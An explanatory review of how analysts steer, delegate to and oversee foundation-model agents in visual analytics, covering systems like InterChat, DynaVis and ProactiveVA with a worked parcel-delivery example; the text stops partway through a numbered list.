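# Human steering of foundation-model agents in visual analytics: feedback, delegation and oversight

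## What does it mean to steer an agent in visual analytics?

In visual analytics, a person reasons about data using interactive charts supported by computation. *Human-Computer Collaboration for Visual Analytics* (Monadjemi, Guo and colleagues, 2023) traces the field to the United States of the early 2000s, when the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina showed how much help decision-makers needed with large amounts of information. Cook and Thomas defined it in 2005 as the science of analytic reasoning with the help of visual interactive interfaces, and Keim and colleagues added automated analysis to the definition in 2008. Computers have therefore done part of the work almost from the start, but in the last few years software has begun to choose more of that work for itself.

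*Foundation model assisted visual analytics* (Hutchinson, Jianu et al., 2025) describes foundation models as deep learning models that learn from broad data and then serve a wide range of tasks. Large language models handle text. Multimodal models also read images, but they are less adept with charts because they were trained on natural photographs. An agent is a system built on such a model that plans and carries out several steps with tools (a database query, a Python script, a charting library), using each result to choose the next step. The analyst is the person asking the question and responsible for the conclusions, whatever their job title. Steering is any act by which the analyst changes what the agent does next. Researchers study how analysts express what they want, how much they delegate, and whether they notice when the agent has gone wrong.

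### From a question to a chart

Luo, Shen and Luo (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Visual Analytics*, a preprint survey of 55 systems, divide the work into four stages that long predate agents. Data processing turns raw records into a table fit for charting. Visual mapping assigns the table's columns to positions, colours and shapes. View transformation covers zooming, filtering, drilling down and linking views. Presentation, the last stage, covers annotating, summarising and storytelling. In an ordinary tool, the analyst does all this by hand and so sees each choice as they make it.

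An agent can take over any of these stages. The CoDA system profiles a dataset and identifies the transformations it needs without loading the full data into the language model. LightVA turns a broad goal, such as identifying high-risk events, into particular charts. It then combines the tasks a user chooses into one dashboard, where a selection in one view applies to the others. In a system by Gyarmati and colleagues, a vision-language model writes the text around the charts and assembles the report. Luo and colleagues add two activities to the classic pipeline, planning before the first stage and keeping a running memory of the analysis throughout. A multimodal model can also examine the rendered chart, which only people used to do, and help to form a finding from it, as Hutchinson and colleagues point out.

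An invented case shows what this does to the analyst's position. Someone at a parcel company asks an agent why late deliveries rose in the northern region last quarter. The agent returns a line chart with a steep climb, a bar chart of carriers, and a sentence that blames one of them. On the way it has settled at least the following:

- Which rows to keep. Cancelled orders, returns and orders without a final scan may all drop out. If the scanners at one depot failed in August, that depot's late parcels disappear with the gaps.
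- What "late" means: past the date the company first promised, or past the revised date after a rescheduling.
- Which join to use between the order table and the scan table. An order can travel in several parcels, so a careless join produces one row per parcel, and one late order in three parcels turns into three late deliveries.
- Which comparison to draw. Suppose the region shipped 10,000 orders in spring with 500 late, and 14,000 in summer with 700 late. The count has risen by 40% and the rate has stayed at 5%.
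- Which chart to show, with which axis, and which words to put beside it.

Only the join is clearly a bug. The rest are judgement calls that a competent analyst could accept or overrule in a sentence, if they know the agent made them.

This case illustrates most of the field's terms. The analyst gives explicit feedback when they deliberately state a goal, instruction, correction, approval or rejection, such as "use the date we first promised". If they drag a selection around three depots and linger on one, and the agent infers an interest in that depot, the agent is using implicit feedback. Delegation means granting the agent authority over some part of the analysis, such as letting it pick the comparison quarter without asking. In mixed-initiative interaction, either side may start, interrupt or hand over a step. The chart's provenance is the record of the data, steps, settings and software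 states that produced it, which someone would need to find the faulty join a month later.

### Roles and levels of autonomy

Luo and colleagues find that four roles recur in the software, sometimes as separate agents and sometimes as parts of one. A planner clarifies the request and breaks it into tasks. For the parcel company, it might first check that the rise is real and then compare carriers and depots. A creator writes the query or the chart code and runs it. A reviewer checks the output's syntax, appearance and match with the request, and sends it back if it fails. A context manager stores the dialogue, scripts and intermediate results, so that a request for "the same chart for the south" still makes sense ten minutes later.

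The reviewer may miss some errors. Luo and colleagues report that ChartEdit and MatPlotAgent did better when their reviewers could see the rendered chart as well as its code, which helps with layout and labels. However, a tripled parcel count comes from a query that runs without errors and produces a clean chart, so a reviewer that shares the creator's assumption about the tables may well miss it.

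The same survey sorts systems into four levels of autonomy by how their parts fit together. The counts in the last column come from adding up the entries in the survey's main table.

| Level | What sets it apart | Examples | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reactive single agent | A lone creator runs predefined skills, with no breakdown of the task | Chat2VIS, ncNet | 14 |
| 2. Predefined multi-agent | Several agents work in a fixed sequence, without self-correction | LEVA, LIDA | 25 |
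| 3. Reflective hierarchical agent | The system splits the task as it goes, and a reviewer prompts revisions before the user sees the result | CoDA, DataNarrative | 13 |
| 4. Evolvable proactive agent | The system rearranges its own workflow and anticipates what the user needs | LightVA, FlowForge, ProactiveVA | 3 |

Thirty-nine of the 55 systems thus sit at the two lower levels, where by definition the software does not correct itself. Luo and colleagues define agentic visual analytics as the work of agents that plan, execute, evaluate and iterate across the whole pipeline. Most of their corpus barely qualifies under that definition, or under the stricter reading of "agent" as something that uses each result to choose the next step. The boundaries between levels are also less clear than they look in a table. The survey places a system by Shao and colleagues at Level 2, yet describes a reviewer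 in it that validates and corrects the creator's reasoning. More than half of the corpus dates from 2025 or later, so the distribution may soon change.

The levels describe a system's architecture, not how much control people have over it. LightVA, at the top level, lets the analyst approve, reorder or change the plan, and even switch two tasks from parallel to serial. Chat2VIS, at the bottom level, has no plan to approve. Luo and colleagues argue that people must move from operator to supervisor as autonomy rises. How well people supervise is a separate question, and it is hard to answer from this corpus because Luo and colleagues excluded purely human-centred design studies that introduced no new system.

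### The older argument over delegation

The disagreement about how much to delegate to agents is older than language models. In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, Shneiderman and Maes (1997) debated it before two conference audiences. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, act in rapid and reversible steps, and see the effect within about a tenth of a second. His best example was a display of 4,700 young offenders in Maryland, plotted by age and by days until a decision on their treatment. It showed odd yellow lines that his team at first took for a bug, but they turned out to be drug busts, with cases from the same county and day and on the same charge. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything people notice by eye in this way.

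Maes replied that computing environments were growing too large and changeable for people to manage by hand, and that overloaded people delegate. She compared using an agent to leaving a car with a mechanic, where the owner gives up control over the details and doesn't much mind as long as the job comes out more or less right. She also called agents and direct manipulation complementary, and wanted users to be able to bypass the agent whenever they liked.

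By the end, Maes and Shneiderman had moved much closer, and their remaining disagreement had much to do with the kind of task. Maes said she worked on problems where errors do little harm, such as recommending the wrong web page. Shneiderman's users were professionals with well-structured data. An analyst working with an agent is partly in both situations. The comparison with a mechanic is weaker here, because a chart built on the wrong rows looks like any other chart, whereas a car owner can hear a rattle that the repair didn't fix.

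Two years later, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* treated the choice between acting and holding back as a calculation. Several of its twelve principles are still good advice for an analysis agent, which should ask when a key uncertainty remains, be easy to invoke or stop, limit the harm from wrong guesses, and do less but do it correctly when unsure. Horvitz's test case was LookOut, an addition to Microsoft Outlook that read the email in view and estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut used *p* to decide whether to wait, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

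The decision rests on four values. Write *A* for acting and *G* for the user really having the goal, so that *u(A,G)* is the value of acting when the user wants it and *u(A,¬G)* the value of acting when they do not, with two matching terms for holding back. Acting has the expected value *p·u(A,G) + (1−p)·u(A,¬G)*. Holding back has the same form with its own two values, and the options are equal at

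$$p^*=\frac{u(\neg A,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)}{[u(\neg A,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)]+[u(A,G)-u(\neg A,G)]}$$

The system should act when *p* is above *p\**. If it can also ask the user, there are two thresholds, and it should ask when *p* falls between them. This is because asking is typically worth less than acting when the user has the goal, and more than acting when the user does not. For example, let *p* be the probability that the analyst wants the delivery agent to remove cancelled orders. Suppose removing them is worth 1 if the analyst wants this and 0.1 if not, leaving them is worth 0.6 and 1, and asking is worth 0.9 and 0.8. The agent should then leave the rows alone when *p* is below 0.4, ask when it is between 0.4 and 0.875, and remove them without asking when it is higher. Horvitz observes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in another task, so the threshold for acting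 is higher in that case.

This calculation depends only on what the user wants and has no separate term for whether the agent's work is correct. That omission was tolerable for LookOut because the user could see a wrong appointment's date on the screen and edit it. But an analysis agent can understand exactly what the analyst wants and still count the parcels three times.

### Two axes instead of one

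Engineers had meanwhile come to treat control as a fixed quantity divided between people and machines. The best-known expression of this view is Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) ten-step scale, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides and acts without regard to the human. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects this trade-off and puts human control and automation on separate axes. An airbag needs high automation and low human control because it must deploy before anyone can react. The reverse is true of playing the piano, which people want to do themselves. Shneiderman wants both to be high for complex, poorly understood tasks in varying contexts, which fairly describes most data analysis.

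He also warns against excessive automation and excessive human control. His example of excessive automation is Boeing's MCAS flight-control software, because the user manual did not mention it and pilots had not been trained to override it. Excessive human control can also kill, which is why some railways limit how fast a driver can take a curve. The framework is supported by argument and examples, with no experiment. It helps readers conceive of a design in the upper right corner, but doesn't establish whether a given design gets there.

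Dhanoa, Wolter and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Visualization*, apply the two axes to visualisation agents. They define agentic visualization as integrating agents with interactive visual analysis while balancing the software's autonomy with the analyst's control, and they extract eleven design patterns, largely from systems older than language models. They propose that agents handle the lower part of sensemaking, which includes gathering and processing data, detecting patterns and performing routine operations, while people remain responsible for hypotheses, judgements that depend on context, and conclusions.

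This is a sensible default, but the delivery case shows where it can fail. Row filters and joins are low-level data processing, yet they can decide the conclusion before the analyst has formed a hypothesis. Dhanoa and colleagues describe a related problem with agents that write data stories. Someone must still review the output for accuracy, which is hard for a person who lacks the knowledge to evaluate it. Part of their answer is a provenance log, a shared record of the sources, transformations and filters that people and agents have applied. With such a log the analyst can find the join, but only if they think to look for it.

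### Having controls, feeling in control, and overseeing

Having controls, feeling in control and overseeing an agent effectively are different things, and one can be present without another, though writers on this subject often conflate them. Controls are features of the interface, such as a stop button, an editable plan or an approval step. Feeling in control is the analyst's state of mind. Oversight is effective when the analyst notices that the agent's work is wrong or off course and can correct it in time.

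As early as 1997, Shneiderman and Maes both spoke of users who feel in control, and Shneiderman moved straight from that feeling to users who can take responsibility for their decisions. Yet he also asked researchers to measure performance on realistic tasks first and satisfaction second, which is the right way to avoid confusing the two. The analyst at the parcel company may approve a clear five-step plan, watch each step turn green, and feel strongly in control, but if step two reads "join orders with scans", they have approved the error.

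*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a stricter definition, under which a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to change what happens, and the stop button provides some of it. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including the system, its state, the possible interventions and their consequences (*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, 2025). In the delivery question, the person needs to know that one order can fill several rows. Self-control includes staying attentive after dozens of approvals, and fitting intentions include being willing to make the effort of checking. The definition does not require a feeling of control. It is openly vague about how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", and the answer can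 vary with the setting, so it is more useful for identifying ways oversight can fail than for measuring it.

Oversight can fail through over-reliance, where the analyst accepts wrong output from the agent, or under-reliance, where the analyst rejects correct output. Each needs its own measure, since an analyst who distrusts everything never over-relies. Oversight can also fail because it comes too late. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before any trader can use their authority to intervene. Data analysis usually allows more time. At the parcel company, the analyst can still intervene until somebody cancels the carrier's contract.

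## How do analysts tell the agent what they want?

Analysts usually give an agent its goal in ordinary language, typed or spoken. A sentence of this kind settles the topic of a chart but leaves open most of the choices that decide what the chart will show. Suppose a manager at the parcel company types "show which region performs worst", and the company has three regions:

| Region | Spring orders | Late in spring | Summer orders | Late in summer |
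|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 14,000 | 700 (5%) |
| South | 4,000 | 340 (8.5%) | 4,000 | 320 (8%) |
| West | 9,000 | 270 (3%) | 9,000 | 540 (6%) |

If "worst" means the most late orders, the answer is North, and a bar chart of the summer counts shows it. If it means the highest chance that an order arrives late, the answer is South, and the bars should show rates. If it means where service has worsened most, the answer is West, and the chart needs a line for each region from spring to summer. Someone deciding where to send extra drivers might want the counts, while someone looking for a new fault would want the change. All three charts would be accurate, and the manager may not have noticed that "worst" could mean different things.

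An agent that returns one chart must choose one interpretation of the request. Its language model bases that choice on the wording of the request, the column names, any description of the data it has received, and conventions it learned in training. It may see very little of the data itself. *InterChat* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sends the model only a description of each column, because whole tables do not fit in the prompt and language models reason poorly over long sequences of numbers. The code the model writes then runs on the full table.

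An exchange published by Chen and colleagues shows how a model fills gaps in a request. A user asked for Netflix's stock price in the last five years. The table had five price columns, and the model chose the adjusted closing price and mentioned this in its reply. The reply did not mention that the code counted the five years back from the day it ran, or that the chart therefore covers less than five years of trading, since the data end in May 2024.

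### One request, several valid charts

Most benchmarks for turning language into charts pair each request with one correct answer, but *nvBench 2.0* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) accepts several. Its example is a request for the "gross trend" of comedy and action films by year. "Gross" could refer to the column for local or worldwide takings, and the trend could be drawn as a line or as bars, so four charts are valid.

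They produced many such cases by working backwards from charts to requests. They took a chart with a known specification and loosened parts of it, for instance by replacing "local gross" with a choice between the two columns. A logic solver then listed every combination that followed the rules of chart design, and a language model wrote a request vague enough to fit them all. This produced 7,878 requests with 24,076 valid charts, or about three charts per request.

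The benchmark uses two scores. If *V* is the set of valid charts for a request and *C* is the set of charts that the model returns, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|C\cap V|}{|C|}\qquad\text{recall}=\frac{|C\cap V|}{|V|}$$

Luo, Huang and colleagues told GPT-4o to return between one and five charts to cover the possible readings of a request. Of the charts it returned, 95.5% were valid (precision), but it found only 46.8% of all the valid charts (recall). When only its first chart counted, precision was 97.1%. A single chart from such a model is therefore nearly always defensible, but the analyst can't tell from the chart alone whether it answers a different question from the one they meant. A much smaller model that they trained on the benchmark's reasoning steps reached a recall of about 80%, although its training and test requests came from the same generator.

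These scores are for 2024 models, and newer ones may well do better. The artificial requests are a more lasting limitation. Of these requests, 88% are ambiguous about which column goes to which position, colour or size, 46% about grouping or aggregation, and only 12% about which data to use. These proportions reflect how the generator introduced ambiguity into its charts, so they are weak evidence of how often real analysts are vague about each thing. The ambiguity in "performs worst" is mostly of the rarer kind, where the interpretation changes the conclusion as well as the chart.

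### Asking first, or showing the alternatives

An agent can also ask the analyst to clarify a request. *DV-World* (2026) includes a test of this with a simulated user, who has a hidden document containing the true intent and a fixed answer to each foreseeable question. For example, if the request mentions "recent" figures and the agent asks what that means, the user answers that it means the last three quarters. The test separately scores whether the agent spotted the ambiguity and whether its code applied the right filters.

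Simulated users also answer the questions in *VisInteract* (2026) and *Towards Reliable Agentic Progressive Text-to-Visualization with Verification Rules* (2026). The simulated user in *VisInteract* works from a list of key features and a reference chart, answers only what the system asks, and has no strong preference about anything else. This makes the tests repeatable, but it assumes that users know everything they want before the conversation starts. The parcel manager may not realize that "worst" has three meanings until each chart shows a different region at the top.

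That person would be better off seeing the alternatives. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), which is not specific to charts, has the model list the possible interpretations and answer each one. Three small charts labelled "most late orders", "highest late rate" and "biggest rise" would serve the manager well, but a dozen would be too many, so the agent would still have to judge which differences matter. Both approaches also depend on the agent recognising that a request has more than one reading. Horvitz's rule of asking when the system is moderately unsure doesn't help if the agent is confident in the wrong reading.

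### Pointing as well as typing

Some intentions are hard to put into words at all, such as "the wobbly stretch after the second peak". It is easier to draw a box around it. In one of the sessions that Chen and colleagues recorded, a user looking at Netflix data dragged a box over the months from late February to early May and typed a request for a bar chart of trading volume "in the selected period". The request reaches the output in four steps:

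1. InterChat converts the edges of the box into values on the chart's axes and writes them down as text. It ignores a range that covers less than 5% of its axis, so a wide, flat box counts as a choice of dates.
2. A language model picks out the phrase "the selected period", and the system links it to the box. When there are several gestures, it matches them to phrases by order and then by content, so that "these two time ranges" goes with two boxes and not with a click on a point.
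3. Another model receives the description of the box, the typed request and the column descriptions. It chooses the chart type and the columns, writes the code, adjusts the layout and checks the code for errors.
4. The software runs the code on the full table and draws the chart, on which the user can make another selection.

The user can easily inspect the first two steps. A panel lists each gesture with the range or data items it picked out, and hovering over an entry highlights the matching phrase in the text box. The choices in step three are harder to see because they appear only in the finished chart, a short explanation and the code, which InterChat hides by default. So a user can confirm that the agent has the right months without knowing how it grouped the volumes.

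Freehand drawing leaves the model more to interpret. In one session with the Netflix data, a user sketched an upward stroke and asked for similar stretches, and the model interpreted this as a rise of more than $100 within seven days. In another, the description of a similar sketch specified only a steep rise over a short period, and the code implemented this as a rise of more than 5% over five trading days. Both definitions are reasonable, but they would highlight different parts of the chart, particularly since $100 was a far larger proportion of Netflix's price in some years than in others.

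Chen and colleagues tested InterChat with ten people from the visualization community, who averaged 4.2 years of experience. Each did ten tasks, half using language alone and half using language and gestures. Adding gestures cut the time by 18% on simple tasks and 15% on complex ones, and reduced retries from 0.79 to 0.32 per task. Intent accuracy improved on complex tasks but dropped slightly on simple ones. Across both conditions, InterChat misread the user's intention in 26 of 100 task runs. Users could generally recover within three retries, but they had to notice the misreading first. The researchers acknowledge that InterChat has no mechanism for verifying its output.

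A related tool, *VizTA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), lets a reader drag part of a chart, such as the curve in a violin plot, into a question like "why does the curve change in width?" The curve becomes a tag that carries an identifier and the underlying values. The reply contains small numbered labels, and hovering over a label highlights the mark that the sentence refers to. This helps the reader quickly notice when the assistant is talking about the wrong group, but it does not check the assistant's reasoning. Wang and colleagues report that VizTA rarely got exact values wrong but could make errors when a task required further reasoning from those values.

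VizTA teaches people to read charts of distributions and does not run analyses, so it is more relevant to how users refer to parts of a chart than to how they delegate work. In a study with 24 participants, those using VizTA answered 75.5% of comprehension questions correctly, against 62.5% for those with a plainer chatbot. They also cited 150 meaningful data points in their spoken answers, against 84. Some of the difference, perhaps much of it, must come from the plainer chatbot's loss of access to the chart's data and to background knowledge about the marks, rather than from its lack of pointing. One participant complained that it could not supply precise values.

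Analysts can use either tool only if a chart already shows the relevant pattern and they have the skill to recognise it. They can't draw a box around West's line, for example, if the agent has drawn a bar chart. Other systems extend the same idea to longer analyses by letting people click on an agent's findings to redirect it.

### Writing the terms down in advance

A company that asks about late parcels every week shouldn't have to explain "late" every week. Lee, Kuo and Ma (2026), in *Agentic Dashboards*, propose a written specification that stays in force while an agent builds and rearranges a dashboard. They group its contents under three headings:

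- The purpose covers what the experts need to understand or decide, who they are, and where they will use the dashboard.
- Inputs, results and use cover the data sources and any facts about them that the agent should not guess, the kinds of evidence or views to produce, and how a selection in one view affects the others.
- Bounds and assurance cover the actions that the agent may not take or must get approved, and the checks that it must run, with a response for each failure.

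For the parcel company, the specification could define "late" as past the first promised date and "performance" as the late rate. It could also require the agent to get approval before removing any orders. A validation check could compare the number of distinct orders with the number of rows after the join, which would expose the tripled parcels from the earlier example. The agent would still choose the views and their layout.

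A sentence in a specification is still only text for a model to interpret. Lee and colleagues recognise this and suggest that ordinary program code may have to enforce the rules that should not depend on interpretation. The order count is a good candidate, because a few lines of code can do it the same way every time. "Choose a suitable comparison" is not. (Editing the agent's plan for a single analysis is a different form of control, and the handover of control between analyst and agent is its proper place.)

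In the proposal's worked example, an expert asks how a city's air quality was different in July, and the agent composes a daily trend, a map of monitoring stations and a chart by wind direction. The expert then selects the stations along a highway and asks what is different there. The agent separates those stations in the trend, adds a comparison of pollutants and proposes removing the wind chart, which the expert approves. Each view keeps a record of its data, method, assumptions and checks, where the expert can see how the agent understood the question. The record would be worth opening because "different in July" doesn't specify a baseline, and the agent could plausibly compare July with the rest of the year or with the previous July.

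The proposal relies on people other than the analyst for much of the required knowledge. The dashboard's designers write the specification after working with subject experts, and they have to anticipate which mistakes matter. An analyst who inherits the specification still needs to know what it defines. Otherwise, a request for what "performs worst" will produce a chart of rates without the analyst seeing that someone chose rates as the measure. It is unknown whether this works better than conversation, because the proposal describes future systems and has no user study. Lee and colleagues also warn that a traceable analysis can still be wrong.

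### Controls made to order

Typing is a poor way to make small adjustments. Few people know in advance that they want axis labels at 45 degrees, and repeatedly typing "a bit less" is tedious. *DynaVis* (Vaithilingam, Glassman and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to make the requested change and build a small control for adjusting it. For example, after "compare only MSFT and IBM", the chart drops the other companies and a panel gains a checkbox for each company. The control consists of interface code and a function that updates the relevant chart properties when the user changes a setting. These later changes take effect immediately because they don't involve the model.

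In the DynaVis study, 24 participants edited one chart with DynaVis and another with a version that offered only typed commands and a few standard controls. They typed an average of 2.67 commands per task with DynaVis, compared with 8.4 in the plainer version, and used the generated controls about 13 times per task. Tasks took an average of 6 minutes 36 seconds with DynaVis and 7 minutes 22 seconds without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Seven participants failed a subtask with the plainer version and two with DynaVis. Eight of those nine failures came from the same subtask, where the model (GPT-3.5) wrote dates in a format that the charting software could not read, so the advantage in reliability may be narrower than it looks.

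A generated control immediately shows the user how the model understood the request. If someone asks to compare two companies and the panel shows a slider for line thickness, the mistake is obvious. A drop-down menu can also reveal options the user hadn't considered. In a scenario the researchers invented, a consultant asks for the legend on the left, then finds that the top left corner looks better. But users can't see the agent's other assumptions if no control represents them. For example, the parcel manager can't tell from a checkbox for each region how the agent defined "late".

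Earlier systems came closer to addressing this problem. Vaithilingam and colleagues describe Eviza and BOLT, which responded to vague words by showing a control for the value they had inferred. For example, a user who asked for the "largest earthquakes in California" could adjust the minimum magnitude. A menu beside the manager's chart offering "count", "rate" and "change" would do the same for "worst", and it would reveal the ambiguity without interrupting anyone. Eviza and BOLT accepted only a predefined grammar of commands, so their designers could anticipate where vague words would appear, whereas a language model would have to identify them itself.

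Seven participants in the DynaVis study said the generated controls made them feel more in control. That is a good reason to provide such controls, but participants made edits the researchers had chosen, so the study did not test whether they would notice a wrong analysis.

### Does natural language remove the need for expertise?

Research on these interfaces often starts from the claim that natural language opens data analysis to people without technical training. The claim holds for one kind of expertise, knowing how to use the software. Someone who can type "rotate the labels" no longer has to find the right menu or know that label angles are listed under "ticks". In the DynaVis study, none of the participants had used Vega-Lite, the underlying charting language, and most completed every edit.

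Technical vocabulary still matters. Vaithilingam and colleagues noticed that some participants who were not proficient with charting libraries misnamed the parts of a chart, such as by asking to change the "visibility of the strokes" when they wanted to filter the data. The model interpreted the request correctly in three such cases and produced a wrong chart in two. Five cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that not knowing the right terms can still lead to a wrong chart.

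The best evidence for the claim comes from VizTA. Participants who scored lower on a chart-reading test answered 70.8% of the questions correctly with it, about the same as the 68.8% for higher scorers using the plainer chatbot. But all participants had passed a screening test, most were graduate students, and VizTA is designed for settings where a visualization expert has already prepared the chart and can supply background on the data. Wang and colleagues also observed that some of the lower scorers relied heavily on its guidance. InterChat doesn't test the claim, because it was designed for experienced analysts and evaluated with them.

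In all three studies the researchers also supplied the goals. Participants had to express a task and sometimes choose a detail, such as which two periods to compare, but they seldom had to decide what was worth asking. The parcel manager does have to decide that, and needs to know the business to see that a count makes small regions look better. Judging the answer also takes some statistics. If the manager asks whether South has improved, an agent can correctly reply that its late rate fell from 8.5% to 8%. But with 4,000 independent orders in each season, the standard error of that difference is about 0.6 percentage points, so the improvement could easily be chance. A manager who doesn't know to ask about chance will get a fluent answer and a correct chart, and may reward the wrong depot.

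## What does the agent learn from the analyst's actions and corrections?

An agent can learn from an analyst's actions as well as from typed requests. When analysts drag points around, group documents, hesitate over a filter or go back to an earlier view, software can record these actions and estimate what they want. Such implicit feedback requires no extra effort from the analyst, but the same action can have several explanations, so the agent may learn something the analyst never meant. Analysts make corrections on purpose, but the agent has to store them and find them again when they apply.

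### Moving points on a map

*LLM-Augmented Semantic Steering of Text Embedding Projection Spaces* (Liu, Krokos and colleagues, 2026) describes semantic interaction, a line of research in which software treats an analyst's changes to a layout as evidence of what the analyst considers similar. This research began long before language models could help. The paper's examples include 2012 work by Endert, Fiaux and North on text documents, and Dis-Function, a 2012 system by Brown and colleagues that learns a measure of distance from the user's feedback.

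These systems show a collection as a map, with a dot for each item and similar items close together. To draw the map, the software needs a number for how different two items are. A simple choice is the weighted squared distance

$$d^2=\sum_k w_k\,(x_k-y_k)^2$$

where *x<sub>k</sub>* and *y<sub>k</sub>* are the two items' values on feature *k*, and *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight of that feature. The weights add up to 1. Otherwise the software could bring any two items together by shrinking every weight, and it would learn nothing.

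Suppose the parcel company maps its complaint letters and scores each one on how much it concerns money and how much it concerns drivers. Two letters differ by 3 on money and by 0.5 on drivers. With equal weights, the squared distance between them, *d²*, is 0.5 × 3² + 0.5 × 0.5² = 4.625. When an analyst drags one letter next to the other, the software brings them closer by reducing the weight of money, where they differ most, to 0.1 and raising the weight of drivers to 0.9. *d²* is then 0.1 × 3² + 0.9 × 0.5² = 1.125, and the distance itself falls by about half.

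The new weights apply to every other letter too. For example, two letters that differ by 0.5 on money and by 3 on drivers also had a *d²* of 4.625, but it rises to 8.125, so they move apart. A single drag can therefore reorganise the whole map around the subject of drivers, and the analyst doesn't need to know that the weights exist.

This is useful if the analyst moved the letter because both complaints were about a rude driver. But the analyst may have moved it because its dot was covering a label, or to gather the letters they had already read into one corner. The software receives the same coordinates either way. If the analyst was only tidying up, the weights should not change.

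Even a drag that does mean "same topic" doesn't determine the exact weights. Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would also bring the two letters closer, as would 0 and 1, which ignores money. With hundreds of features, a huge number of weightings fit the same drag. The analyst may also have had a reason that no feature records, such as knowing that both customers live on the same street. Further drags narrow the options, so it makes sense for software to adjust the weights only slightly after the first one. The software could also display the weights. With two named features, an analyst can see that money has dropped to 0.1 and object.

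### Putting the inference into words

That check no longer works on most modern text maps, which position documents by their embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. No single number in it stands for "money" or "drivers", so a list of new weights would mean nothing to the analyst. Liu and colleagues instead have a language model write the inference down:

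1. The analyst selects a few documents and groups them.
2. The model writes a "cluster card" for each group, with a name, a short description and criteria for what belongs and what doesn't. It cannot change which documents the analyst put in the group.
3. The model compares each of the other documents with the cards. If one card fits, the model writes a short note on how the document matches it. If the evidence is weak or several cards fit, it leaves the document alone.
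4. The software blends the embedding of each note with the embedding of the original document, and redraws the map.

The blend is

$$E'=(1-\alpha)\,E_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,E_{\text{aug}}$$

where *E*<sub>base</sub> is the document's own embedding and *E*<sub>aug</sub> is the embedding of the note. When *α* is 0, the map stays as it was. When *α* is 1, a document with a note gets its position from the note alone.

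Liu and colleagues demonstrated this on 120 Amazon reviews of four kinds of product, half positive and half negative. The map reorganised by product when they grouped a few examples by product, and by opinion when they grouped examples by opinion. A review that complained of a tight fit and uncomfortable material appeared among the clothing reviews on one map and among the negative reviews on the other. An analyst who groups three such reviews could mean either, but can at least read on the card which meaning the model inferred and revise it if it is wrong.

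The researchers simulated all the analysts in the evaluation by drawing five papers at random from each of four groups in a collection of 112 visualization papers, and then measured how well the new map matched the groups. On average, 5.5 of a paper's ten nearest neighbours came from its own group before steering, and 6.5 did with *α* at 0.75. Replacing the notes with random text of the same length from the same paper made the map worse, so the gain must come from the notes' content. Using more than about five examples per group brought little further improvement.

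The number of papers these few examples affected is more striking than the gain. With one example per group, the model wrote notes for about 13% of the remaining papers, and with five, about 96%. Liu and colleagues describe this as selective extension, but twenty examples changed the position of nearly every paper on the map. That was reasonable in this test because every paper belonged to one of the four groups. A real collection will contain documents that fit none of the analyst's groups, and the test doesn't show how often the model would leave those without notes. The analyst may also mistake well-separated clusters for a discovery, when the model wrote the notes in order to separate them. Liu and colleagues say that such a map reflects the analyst's purpose and isn't a neutral picture of the collection, but someone who sees only a screenshot of it in a report won't know that.

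### From a workspace to a report

People who analyse documents often arrange them on a large canvas, where they pile up related items, highlight names and attach notes. Tang, Krokos and colleagues (2024), in *Steering LLM Summarization with Visual Workspaces for Sensemaking*, tested whether a language model writes a better summary if it receives this arrangement along with the documents. The analyst could then revise the report by moving a document to another pile instead of typing an instruction. The study and the work on cluster cards both come from the Virginia Tech group of Chris North, who also co-wrote the 2012 paper on semantic interaction.

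The task was a fictional intelligence exercise with 40 documents, 23 of them relevant to a planned attack. A good summary had to identify the people, dates, places and events in each strand of the plot. Tang and colleagues arranged the documents on a digital whiteboard, then extracted its highlights, notes, clusters and connecting lines and added them to GPT-4o's prompt as structured text. They ran each version ten times and scored the summaries out of 33 points.

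| What GPT-4o received | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 40 documents, without the workspace | 34.4% |
| Only the relevant documents | 45.5% |
| The relevant documents in clusters | 65.2% |
| The same clusters with names | 75.9% |
| Named clusters, highlights and notes | 84.2% |

Sorting the relevant documents into clusters added almost 20 points, more than any other single step in the table. Connecting lines helped somewhat when GPT-4o had nothing else from the workspace but lowered the score when it already had the clusters. If this holds elsewhere, an analyst with limited time would do better to cluster documents and name the clusters than to draw connecting lines.

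GPT-4o would probably score below 84% with a real analyst's canvas, because Tang and colleagues built theirs from the answer key, with correct clusters and notes that identified the plot's central coordinator. GPT-4o also did the grading. In an earlier study, eight people who worked on the same documents without this ideal workspace averaged 19 points out of 33, or 58%, so their canvases would presumably have contained some wrong clusters and missed some relevant documents. The experiment shows that GPT-4o can make good use of a correct layout, but not whether it would question a wrong one or write a fluent report around it.

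Analysts also keep rearranging the workspace after they have read the first draft. *Steering LLM Summarization* treats the workspace as finished, while *Agentic Reasoning and Refinement through Semantic Interaction* (2025), also from North's group, deals with the later changes. One agent uses the newly added actions to infer what the analyst wants and plans a revision. The plan states the inferred intention in words, much as a cluster card does. A second agent then updates the report according to the plan. In a case study, this produced better-targeted revisions than a version without the first agent, but a case study can't establish how often the inference is right.

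### Treating hesitation as a request for help

An agent can also respond to behaviour that the analyst is barely aware of, such as a long pause. For *ProactiveVA*, Zhao, Shu and colleagues (2025) began by watching ten postgraduates search a large set of messages for public safety events. The participants thought aloud while the software logged their actions, so the researchers could match 105 problems to what people were doing at the time. Of these problems, 53 were about understanding the data, 23 were about using the software, and 29 were failures to complete the task properly, such as forgetting a location or repeating a wrong conclusion. People typically took two to three seconds between actions, and a series of longer pauses often suggested hesitation.

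The agent that the researchers then built works in five steps:

1. The software logs each action, including the view, the data involved and the time since the previous action.
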